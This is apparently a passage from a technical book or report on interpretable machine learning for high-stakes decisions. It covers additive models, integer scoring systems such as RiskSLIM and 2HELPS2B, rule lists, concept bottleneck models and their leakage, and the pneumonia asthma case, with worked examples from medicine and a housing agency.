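These constraints are useful where data are thin and people have good reason to expect an input to affect the score in one direction. They also make a score easier to defend, since nobody has to explain to a claimant why punctuality counted against them. But a constraint can flatten a real pattern as easily as an accidental one. If the constraint applies during training, an unconstrained, correlated input may also absorb part of the pattern, so the developer should compare the other inputs' curves before and after adding the constraint.

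### What a curve does not show

Hospital data can contain real patterns that run opposite to the expected direction. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) on 24,508 intensive care records to predict death. In one of them, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the risk generally rises with high systolic blood pressure but dips near 175, 200 and 225. Doctors use those values as treatment thresholds, so patients just above them probably get more aggressive care, which lowers their risk.

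The dips improve the predictions as long as doctors keep treating patients the same way. They don't mean that raising a patient's blood pressure from 174 to 176 would protect anyone. If a hospital read the curve as a causal effect and withdrew treatment from these "low-risk" patients, it would remove the reason their risk was low. A monotonic constraint would hide the dips, which might prevent this mistake but would overstate the risk of patients just above each threshold.

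Data preparation can also cause a dip. The same EBM showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332 on a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood. Staff often do not take this measurement for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the dataset had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The drop therefore reflects the patients nobody measured. A model with smooth curves could not represent such a sudden drop and instead understated the risk for patients across the whole region from 300 to 600.

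Correlated inputs can make a model's weights misleading. Suppose two inputs are exact copies of each other and their weights should add up to 0.8. Weights of 0.8 and 0, 0.4 and 0.4, or 0 and 0.8 all give identical predictions, so the training method, not the data, determines which weights the model ends up with. A reader who sees only a model that gives one input a weight of 0 may conclude that the input has no effect.

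Chang and colleagues found something close to this in the records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, a well-known dataset for studying racial bias in predictions of reoffending. They compared four ways of training an additive model on the same six inputs:

| Method | How it builds curves | AUC | What the curves suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Small trees, inputs in rotation | 0.743 | A clear effect of race |
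| EBM-BF | Small trees, always on the most useful input | 0.745 | Almost no effect of race |
| Spline | Smooth curves | 0.743 | A strong effect of race; risk rises steeply with length of stay |
| FLAM | Flat steps, with a penalty on every jump | 0.742 | An effect of race; none of length of stay |

The AUCs varied by about 0.015 between repeated runs, so these differences are too small to be meaningful. An official who trained only EBM-BF could honestly report that race hardly affects the score, even though other inputs carried the same information. Removing race from the ordinary EBM raised its prediction error by only 0.1% overall, but by 6% for Asian defendants. The data included only 31 Asian defendants, so the 6% figure is very uncertain, but it shows how an average can hide a change that affects few people.

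The ambiguity remains even if everyone agrees to use EBMs. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained EBMs on American census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. With default settings, sex was the fourth most important input. They then searched for settings that also narrowed the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners. Sex fell to tenth place, and the AUC stayed at about 0.93. But marital status and whether someone is a husband or a wife remained in the model as proxies for sex.

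Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which curve is right. Chang and colleagues compared several kinds of additive model on ten datasets, and the average AUCs of the best four differed by about 0.002. They also kept the inputs of real cases, generated new outcomes from curves they chose, and checked how closely each method recovered those curves. Each method tended to do best when it had also produced the true curves. EBMs produced a jump in risk near a blood pressure of 225 even when the true curve was smooth. In the worst cases, EBMs recovered the true curves less well than FLAM and only slightly better than splines.

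The paper still recommends tree-based methods such as EBMs, because they spread credit over more inputs and catch sudden jumps like the one at 332. Rich Caruana co-wrote both this paper and the papers on which EBMs are based. The housing agency would be safer training more than one kind of additive model and trusting a pattern in a curve only if it appears in all of them. Even then, the curve shows only how the model uses an input, which is enough to check a score but not to predict what would happen if a claimant's circumstances changed.

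### Scoring systems and the trouble with rounding

A scoring system adds up points and uses a short table to convert the total to a risk. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives the example of CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke. A patient gets one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A panel of experts chose both the inputs and the points.

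Developers who have data often train a logistic regression and round its weights. *FasterRisk* shows how this can go wrong with an example in which LASSO weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 are rounded to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Rounding removes three inputs from the model, which lowers the predicted log-odds by 0.85 for anyone to whom all three apply. It also makes the two largest weights equal, though the first was two thirds bigger than the second. The LASSO had already shrunk all the weights before rounding.

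Many developers therefore scale the weights up first. Multiplying all six by 3.45 makes the largest equal to 5, and rounding then gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which preserves the proportions well. But the total is no longer in log-odds. Ignoring the constant, the first input alone implied a probability of 81% before scaling, while its score of 5, read as log-odds, implies 99%. People still come out in nearly the right order, so the AUC barely changes, but the stated risks are far too extreme. Dividing the total by 3.45 before converting it to a probability corrects them. This only changes the risk table, so the person adding up the points never sees the division.

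### Searching for the best whole-number model

Instead of rounding afterwards, a developer can search among whole-number models from the start. Ustun and Rudin define the task as choosing the weights that minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ sᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of inputs with a non-zero weight)

where every weight must be a whole number, for example between −5 and 5. Here n is the number of past cases, sᵢ is person i's total including the constant, and yᵢ is +1 if the outcome happened to that person and −1 if it did not. The logarithm measures the misfit. With a total of 2, it is 0.13 if the outcome happened and 2.13 if it did not, so confident mistakes cost the most.

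C₀ is the penalty for each input the model uses. Unlike the LASSO's penalty, it is the same for a weight of 5 as for a weight of 1, so it removes inputs without shrinking the weights of the others.

The difficulty is the number of candidates. One test dataset has 36 inputs, and there are about 38 billion ways to choose five of them and give each a non-zero whole number from −5 to 5, before choosing the constant.

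Ustun and Rudin's method, *RiskSLIM*, avoids trying every combination of whole-number weights. It divides the possible weights into regions and solves an easier problem in each one. The easier problem allows fractional weights and replaces the true misfit with flat surfaces that lie on or below it, so its solution gives an optimistic estimate of how good any model in the region could be. If this estimate is worse than the best whole-number model found so far, RiskSLIM discards the region. Otherwise it splits the region further. When the solution has whole-number weights, RiskSLIM computes their true misfit and adds a flat surface at that point, which makes later estimates more accurate.

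The search ends when no remaining region could contain a better model, which proves that the model found is the best possible for the training data under the chosen restrictions. If it still performs badly, the cause is the restrictions or the data, not the search. On an artificial problem with 20 inputs, an older method of this type was still far from the best model after six hours. RiskSLIM found a good one in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours.

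The following results are for the dataset with 36 inputs, which covers 32,561 people from the 1994 American census. The task was again to predict an income above $50,000, using at most five inputs. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated risk and the actual rate among people with the same total.

| Method | AUC | Calibration error | Inputs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round each weight | 0.787 | 10.5% | 2 |
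| Scale the largest weight to 5, then round | 0.813 | 19.5% | 3 |
| Give each input +1 or −1 | 0.814 | 25.4% | 5 |
| Round 1,100 regressions, adjust the points, keep the best | 0.854 | 3.1% | 5 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.854 | 2.6% | 5 |

Simple rounding did much worse than RiskSLIM, but careful rounding of many models did almost as well. On a dataset of 961 mammograms, the scale-and-round method had a slightly higher AUC than RiskSLIM (0.846 against 0.843) but a much higher calibration error (16.2% against 5.0%). RiskSLIM finished its proof within the 20-minute limit on only two of the six datasets.

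*FasterRisk*, which Rudin also co-wrote, gives up the proof to run faster. It builds a regression one input at a time and keeps the ten best partial models at each stage, because the best single input may not belong to the best set of five. These models have fractional weights without LASSO shrinkage. It then swaps inputs in and out to collect other models that fit almost as well. Finally, it scales each model's weights by up to 20 multipliers. For each multiplier, it rounds the weights one at a time, choosing the rounding that it estimates will worsen the fit least. The risk table accounts for the multiplier, as in the division by 3.45 above.

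In the paper's tests, FasterRisk took minutes at most and gave higher AUCs than RiskSLIM. On a set of credit applications with many correlated inputs, RiskSLIM hit the 15-minute limit for every model with more than one input. FasterRisk also returns many scorecards instead of one. Two of its scorecards for the mammogram data have test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. One uses whether a lesion is oval, and the other replaces that input with a second age cut-off. A clinic can pick the scorecard whose inputs its staff record more reliably.

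### Totalling a seizure score by hand

Doctors in several American hospitals use continuous EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to catch seizures that have no visible signs. It needs costly equipment and specialist staff, so they want to know which patients to keep monitoring. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used RiskSLIM and 5,427 recordings to build a score for this purpose, with at most six inputs. They named it 2HELPS2B, after its items:

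- Brief rhythmic discharges: 2 points
- Periodic discharges on one side of the brain, or either of two related patterns: 1 point
- Any earlier seizure: 1 point
- Isolated epileptic discharges: 1 point
- Any periodic or rhythmic pattern that repeats more than twice a second: 1 point
- Fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of another pattern: 1 point

Suppose a patient had a seizure years ago and their recording shows periodic discharges on one side, repeating 2.5 times a second. The past seizure, the one-sided discharges and their rate each add 1 point, and the total of 3 means a 50% risk of a seizure. If a colleague counts only 1.5 discharges a second, the total falls to 2 and the risk to 27%. The two doctors can see exactly which observation they disagree about and how much it changes the risk.

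The risk table is a logistic regression. Its log-odds equal the total score minus 3, so each additional point multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) later tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres, only one of which had supplied data for the original score.

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
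|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Actual rate, original recordings | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Actual rate, new patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The AUC was 0.804, compared with 0.819 in the original data, and the calibration error was 4.0%, within the 5% limit the researchers had set. The score understates the risk at a total of 2, where the actual rate was 34% in both datasets. A hospital could correct this by printing the observed rate in the table, without changing the points.

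The original study also measured how much the simplicity reduced performance. A regression with fractional weights and no limit on the number of inputs used 21 inputs and reached an AUC of 0.837. An ordinary penalised regression under the same restrictions as RiskSLIM had an AUC of 0.821, about the same as 2HELPS2B, but its calibration error was 8.9%, compared with 2.7% for 2HELPS2B. Calibration matters here because doctors choose treatments according to the stated risk.

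The doctors then asked for something even quicker to use. Ustun and Rudin added 20 constraints to the search, including a limit of four inputs and a rule that an earlier seizure could never lower the risk. RiskSLIM found the best model that met all of them, with an AUC of 0.801. The best alternative based on rounding reached about 0.75, and the developers had to train 33,000 regressions to get it. The doctors could therefore see that their extra demands had lowered the AUC by about 0.02, and decide whether the time saved was worth the loss.

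### Rule lists

A *rule list* is a chain of if-then statements that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. The housing agency might use this one:

1. If the claimant has made no late declarations, do not inspect.
2. Otherwise, if the last check was more than three years ago, inspect.
3. Otherwise, if the claimant has changed jobs at least twice, inspect.
4. Otherwise, do not inspect.

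A claimant can find the decisive rule in seconds, without doing any arithmetic. But each rule depends on the ones above it. Under rule 3, for example, claimants who change jobs twice get an inspection only if they did not declare on time, because those who did never reach that rule. A long list is therefore much harder to understand than it seems from reading its rules individually.

Developers can train a rule list in much the same way as a scoring system. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, minimises the share of wrong decisions plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of all decisions. The algorithm rules out every list that starts with a given sequence of rules once it can show that none of them would beat the best list found so far.

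Additive models and rules overlap. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* notes that a developer can convert an additive model with a few stepped curves into a decision tree that tests each input at most once. The agency's four curves have 4, 4, 3 and 3 ranges, which makes 144 combinations, but the tree needs fewer branches. A claimant with no late declarations starts at −2.0 − 0.7 = −2.7. The other three curves can add at most 1.5, which gives −1.2, or a probability of 23%. This is below the threshold of one quarter, so the tree can stop after its first test for these claimants. The first rule in the list above therefore follows exactly from the curves.

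### Reweighting a hospital's fall-risk tool

Many organisations already have a scoring system and want better point values without retraining their staff. One such system is the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool, which nurses fill in every shift by ticking any of 18 items about factors such as age, medication and mobility. The cutoff between low and moderate risk is 6 points, and the cutoff between moderate and high risk is 13. Its designers set the points from published evidence and clinical judgement instead of fitting them to patient data.

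Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, kept the items, the addition and both cut-offs, and relearned only the weights. They required every weight to be zero or more. Within age, medication and equipment, a more serious level could not have a smaller weight than a less serious one. The fitting procedure rewarded totals that fell on the correct side of 6 and of 13, with equal importance for each. Some of the weights changed a great deal:

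| Item | Old points | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Needs assistance to move | 2 | 6.5 |
| Altered awareness of surroundings | 1 | 4.0 |
| Urgent or frequent toilet needs | 2 | 3.4 |
| Aged 80 or over | 3 | 1.4 |
| Procedure under sedation in the past 24 hours | 7 | 2.4 |
| Fall in the six months before admission | 5 | 0 |

The new weights are fractions, so a nurse would probably leave the addition to the hospital's software, but anyone can still check it.

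On about 34,000 hospital stays, the old points had an AUC of 0.86 and the new weights 0.90. Adding 22 variables from the patients' records, such as mobility scores and ward type, raised the AUC only to 0.91. The researchers also trained XGBoost, a black-box model that adds up many decision trees, each of which can combine several inputs. It reached 0.93 with the original 18 items and 0.94 with the extra variables. Reweighting therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the old tool and XGBoost on the same items, but XGBoost was still clearly better.

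These AUCs measure how well the models separate patients labeled high-risk from those labeled low-risk, not how well they predict falls. Only 0.9% of the stays included a fall, and nurses try to prevent falls among the patients they worry about, so the researchers labeled patients by the precautions they received. They counted a patient as high-risk if staff had consistently given many intensive precautions, such as bed alarms or constant observation, and as low-risk if staff had given almost none. They also counted a small number of patients as high-risk because their precautions matched those given just before a fall. The new weights therefore mostly reproduce which patients the nurses treated as at risk. The nurses could see the old score at the time, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

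The weight of zero for a recent fall is suspicious. It is exactly zero both with and without the extra variables, which suggests that the constraint kept it from going negative. Perhaps a previous fall adds little information once the model includes a patient's mobility and awareness, or perhaps nurses don't assign these precautions based on earlier falls. The data can't show which explanation is right, but a clinician can see the zero and ask about it, which would be much harder with the hundred trees of the XGBoost model.

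The paper also counts the patients in each risk category, which allows a rough check against actual falls. Of the 498 stays with a fall, the old points put 183 in the high-risk category and the new weights put 244 there. But the new weights also put 23% of the other patients in that category, up from 13%. Ranking patients only by the three categories gives an AUC of about 0.69 for actual falls with either set of weights. This may understate the benefit of the new weights, because a high-risk patient whom staff protect from falling counts as a false alarm. Still, the evidence for the new weights is much weaker for falls than for the label the researchers chose.

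The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the improvement. In the text, the share of high-risk patients above the cut-off of 13 rises from 29% to 34% with the extra variables, but in the table of counts it rises from 28% to 56%. The claim that the redesign could protect 35 more high-risk patients a week appears to rely on the larger increase.

XGBoost's reliance on particular inputs was less stable than the reweighted tool's. When the researchers varied the number of precautions that made a patient high-risk from four to eight, no item's share of the reweighted tool's total changed by more than 2.9 percentage points, but the estimated importance of needing assistance to move ranged from 11% to 35% in XGBoost. The study used only past records, so it could not test whether nurses using the new weights would prevent more falls.

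## Building readable inputs from images, text and long records

The fall-risk tool has 18 readable inputs because nurses look at each patient and tick boxes. A knee x-ray of 500 by 500 pixels is instead a list of 250,000 brightness values. A radiologist would learn nothing from the weight on any one of them, since the same pixel can show bone in one patient and background in the next. Language models work on words and fragments of words, which are also hard to interpret alone, since "pain" can be part of "chest pain" or "no pain". Each reading in a week of heart monitoring has a clear meaning, but there are far too many to review. Before a developer can use a scoring system or an additive model on such material, someone has to turn it into a short list of named inputs.

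### Concepts between the image and the decision

A *concept bottleneck model* does this in two stages. A concept stage g, usually a neural network, takes the raw data x and predicts concepts that people have named, so c = g(x). A decision stage f then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone, so y = f(c). The idea is older, but most researchers now build on the version in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020).

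Training requires past cases for which people have recorded both the concepts and the outcome. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- **Independent training** fits the concept stage to the recorded concepts, and separately fits the decision stage to the outcomes using the recorded concepts as inputs.
- **Sequential training** fits the concept stage first, then fits the decision stage using the predicted concepts as inputs.
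- **Joint training** fits both stages at once by minimising the error in the decision plus λ times the error in the concepts. With a small λ, the concepts can drift away from their names whenever that improves the decision.

Suppose a decision stage grades knee arthritis from 0 to 3 with this formula (the numbers are invented):

grade = 0.4 × joint-space narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs + 0.2 × calcification

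For one x-ray, the concept stage predicts 1.5 for narrowing, 2.0 for spurs and 0.5 for calcification, each on a scale from 0 to 3. The grade is 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.5. A radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets spurs to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.7. Replacing a predicted concept and recomputing the decision is called a *concept intervention*. It repairs only that case, so the next x-ray with the same flaw will get the same wrong value for spurs.

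### What the first experiments found

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee x-rays with ten concepts rated by radiologists, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes/no concepts such as wing colour. They also trained ordinary networks that predicted the answer directly from the image. The knee error below is the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake in the grade.

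| Model | Error in knee grade (scale 0–3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not make predictions worse on the knee x-rays, but it made bird identification somewhat less accurate. The researchers simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the error on the x-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model did best, because its decision stage was trained on recorded concepts. A joint model with a very small λ became slightly worse when they corrected its concepts.

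No radiologist worked with the model, and some design choices limit what the experiment can show about readable models. The decision stage for the x-rays was a small neural network. When the researchers replaced it with a linear formula, which people could have read, the model was about as accurate before interventions but improved less with them. They could not explain why. The bird labels were also noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having black wings. An intervention on a bird photograph therefore supplied a fact about the species rather than the individual bird, which made the species easier to identify.

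### Information that hides behind a concept's name

The concept stage often outputs a probability, and its exact value can carry information unrelated to the concept. Suppose the housing agency trains a concept stage to detect job changes in claimants' letters. Among letters that report a job change, it outputs 0.91 if the writer was born abroad and 0.97 otherwise. Both values correctly mean "yes", but the decision stage can add more to the score at 0.91 than at 0.97. The agency has removed country of birth from its model, but the "job change" input still carries that information. Researchers call this *leakage*.

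Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, detected leakage by limiting the knee model to one concept at a time. Models that received a single recorded concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models that passed on a single predicted concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as their error of 0.42 with all ten, because the predicted value contained much more information than the concept it was named after.

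Joint training encourages leakage because the error in the decision also shapes the concepts. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when the concept stage was trained without the outcome. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a concept stage to predict "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer to both was always no, so a decision stage that used these concepts to tell odd digits from even ones should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The predicted probability of being a 4 varies with the digit's shape, which helps to identify odd digits.

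Ordinary checks do not reveal the problem. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two models on the same artificial data. Both predicted more than 99% of the concepts and about 99% of the outcomes correctly, so an auditor who compared the predicted concepts with the record would have passed both. But when the researchers set every concept to its true value, one model predicted every outcome correctly and the other only about 70% of them.

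Parisini and colleagues also describe how this could harm a patient. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, with tumour grade as one of its concepts. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept records that. The model may then learn to encode signs of spread in the decimals of the tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade erases those signs without knowing it, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

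To measure leakage, the same researchers compare how much the predicted and the true concept reveal about the outcome:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. If the true record of job changes removes 5% of the uncertainty about overpayments and the predicted record removes 12%, the leakage is 0.07. But a model can have a low score without using its concepts properly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs, and the one with the lowest score, 0.002, predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

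### Repairs and their price

The simplest fix is to train the stages separately and round every concept to yes or no before passing it to the decision stage. The housing agency's 0.91 and 0.97 then both become 1. Parisini and colleagues found no significant leakage in models of this kind. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident about rounding, because in their digit images even a modest number of random, meaningless yes/no concepts captured a good deal of information about the data. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also describes leakage through yes/no values as weaker but still present. Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding an unnamed slot for missing information and forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated, but neither prevented leakage.

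Rounding concepts can lower accuracy only slightly if the list of concepts is long. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compared models with rounded and unrounded concepts on four datasets with 100 to 892 concepts each. Rounding lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points.

When the list of concepts is short, preventing leakage can greatly reduce accuracy. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained model, a type with very little leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3%, and interventions still improved it. To achieve this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a training penalty for mistakes that remain when every concept has its true value. For each species, the two models had an average of 4.3 of their five largest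 weights in common, about as many as two independently trained models with different random starting points. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign, and that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than the same one from an inaccurate model.

The overlap in weights suggests that both models use the named concepts in similar ways. But the extra 26 percentage points come from values that nobody can name, so those values must determine the answer for many birds. That may be acceptable for identifying birds, but a benefit claimant could not contest any of the 500 unnamed values. Parisini and colleagues give advice that suits high-stakes decisions better. Before building the model, the developer should test whether the recorded concepts are enough to predict the outcome. If they are not, and nobody can record more, a concept bottleneck model is unsuitable for the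 task.

In seven of nine comparisons, Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when a linear decision stage was too simple for the task. A developer who insists on the simplest formula may therefore push complexity into the concepts, where it is harder to see. An additive model, which fits a curve for each concept, might avoid some of this leakage and still be readable.

Another weakness is that correcting one concept normally leaves all the others unchanged. Park's paper addresses this with a model that learns typical combinations of concepts. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two combinations for a photograph of a bird. Under the "all black" combination, the bird has a black crown with probability 0.9 and a black throat with probability 0.8. Under the other, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. The predicted probability of a black throat is then 0.5. If a user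 confirms that the crown is black, the probability of the "all black" combination rises to 0.9, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

On the bird photographs, five corrections raised the accuracy of Park's model from 72% to 97%, while an ordinary model with yes/no concepts reached 77%. These corrections again used facts about the species, so the gains would probably be smaller on x-rays. Users also make mistakes, and when Park made a random 20% of the corrections wrong, the new model was no better than the others unless it had been given the error rate. The method makes decisions a little harder to follow, because when a radiologist changes one concept, others change too.

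### Features that language models propose or extract

Recording concepts by hand takes a lot of expert time, so developers have begun to automate it. In "label-free" concept models, a language model proposes the concepts and a second model labels the data. Park tested this approach on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. A GPT model had generated the 143 concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, provided the labels. The table shows accuracy before and after the simulated user revealed 50 concepts.

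| Model | No concepts revealed | 50 concepts revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free model | 86.7% | 77.8% |
| Independent yes/no concepts | 86.8% | 89.3% |
| Park's model | 87.7% | 89.9% |

All three models looked about equally good until their concept values were replaced with the "true" ones. The label-free model then became much worse, while the other two improved. Part of the reason for the decline may be technical, since the label-free model uses continuous scores and a yes/no answer does not translate neatly into one. The improvement in the other two is less reassuring than it looks because the "true" values were CLIP's labels. The test shows that these models work well with those labels, but not that a person looking at the photograph would agree with them.

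*Scaling Clinician-Grade Feature Generation from Clinical Notes with Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) presents SNOW, a system of language-model agents that propose, extract, validate and combine features from clinical notes without human involvement. A prediction model using SNOW's features had an AUC of 0.761, compared with 0.771 for features clinicians made by hand and 0.691 for the baseline features alone. SNOW also did better than methods that convert notes into unnamed numerical features, so using readable features did not reduce accuracy here. The paper describes SNOW as matching the clinicians, but the reported uncertainty of 0.04 to 0.08 is too large to rule out a real difference.

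In SNOW, a language-model agent checks the work of other language-model agents, and they may share the same misreadings. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) also relies on a language model, to name features. The researchers used a clinical text model to predict from discharge notes whether patients would die within 30 days, and looked for features that had formed inside it. They gave a language model the ten passages that most strongly activated each feature and asked for a short description and a judgement on whether the concept was related to mortality. They then suppressed features under a strict consensus rule, to avoid removing clinically meaningful ones by mistake. A name based on the ten strongest passages may still be wrong for notes in which the feature is only weakly active.

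People can check an extracted feature without understanding how the language model works. Suppose the housing agency extracts "reports a job change" from letters, and caseworkers read a random sample of 200. They find 40 letters that report a job change. The language model flagged 36 of these and 8 others, so it flagged 90% of the real reports, and 82% of its flags were correct. Of the 40 letters, 10 came from people writing in a second language, and the language model flagged only 6 of those, compared with all 30 of the others. The caseworkers should read the letters before they see the flags, or they may simply agree with the flags.

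### The stage that remains unreadable

A sample like this tests what the concept stage produces, but it doesn't show how. Margeloiu and colleagues investigated this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. The maps highlighted the entire bird for the concept "wing pattern" and missed the leg for "leg colour". This happened with both independent and joint training, although the researchers warn that saliency maps may not suit these models. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) later tested five designs on three image collections and found consistently weak links between concepts and the matching parts of the image, even in highly accurate models. Such a model may be recognising the species and supplying its usual leg colour, in which case it would be wrong about any bird with legs of a different colour.

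When Margeloiu and colleagues predicted the grade of knee x-rays from all ten recorded concepts, the error was 0.16. With predicted concepts, it was between 0.42 and 0.44, depending on the training method. Most of the error therefore comes from predicting the concepts, and using a perfectly readable formula after that step would not remove it.

Language models that handle text directly have the same limit. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (2025) proposes an additive model for clinical notes that shows a doctor how much each part of a note contributed to the prediction, but a language model still converts the words into that contribution. The doctor can still reread the passage, just as a radiologist can look for the spur on the x-ray. A claimant should be able to check the source too, so an agency that extracts "job change" from a letter should store the source sentence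 with the feature.

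## Finding a wrong input effect and correcting it

A model with readable inputs can still contain an effect that would harm people if anyone acted on it. The best-known example comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s, which compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals wanted to admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced if-then rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

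Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) points out in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

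### Why the team rejected the more accurate model

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another it was about 0.02 higher. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to remove it. But they worried because they could not list what else the networks had learned. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network might recommend sending pregnant women home. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma effect but let them correct the weight by hand.

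Caruana and colleagues later returned to the dataset with the smaller gap. It covers 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died. They trained an additive model with a curve for each of 46 inputs, plus ten terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two black-box models built from many decision trees. They did not retrain a neural network, but with a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression, the old one would perform about as well as the additive model.

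The asthma graph showed the familiar pattern of lower predicted risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain showed it too, though nobody had noticed those two effects in the 1990s. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the pneumonia data, the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract about this work, adds that the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain effect, while the rule-based method had not. The team's caution therefore seems justified, because if they had repaired the network for asthma alone, patients with a history of chest pain might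 still have been sent home.

### Errors that a curve can reveal

Treatment can also distort the curve of a numerical input, as it probably did at the blood-pressure thresholds described earlier. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so risk should rise with its level. In recent intensive care records, Lengerich and colleagues found that risk was highest at moderately raised levels, from 3 to 5 mg/dL, and fell sharply above that. In the same records, doctors become much more likely to start a blood-filtering treatment at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL, which supports the explanation that treatment lowers the risk of the sickest patients.

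Some errors come from codes for missing values. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, because staff did not record rates that they considered normal. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found no patient with a recorded rate between 38 and 125. The model filled this gap using the dangerous rates on either side, so it added 0.22 to the log-odds for rates in the gap, while it subtracted 0.04 for a recorded 0. It would therefore give a new patient with a healthy pulse of 70 about 30% higher odds of death than an otherwise identical patient with no recorded pulse. Earlier users of the dataset had missed the problem.

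A jump in risk at a round number usually reflects a rule that people follow, since bodies rarely change abruptly at round numbers. Lengerich and colleagues found that the risk of death from pneumonia rises suddenly when systolic blood pressure drops below 80. They also wrote software that searches for such jumps. It replaces each jump with a straight line between the neighbouring points and calculates how much less likely the recorded outcomes become. If they become much less likely, the jump is probably real. Another test searches for peaks, where risk rises and then falls, but not valleys, because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle.

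When there is little data, a few unusual cases can distort a curve. The pneumonia model predicts a lower risk for patients over 100 than for patients in their eighties, but the dataset has very few people over 95. Caruana and colleagues fitted curves to 100 random resamples of the data, and these varied so much above age 90 that the true risk could well be flat there.

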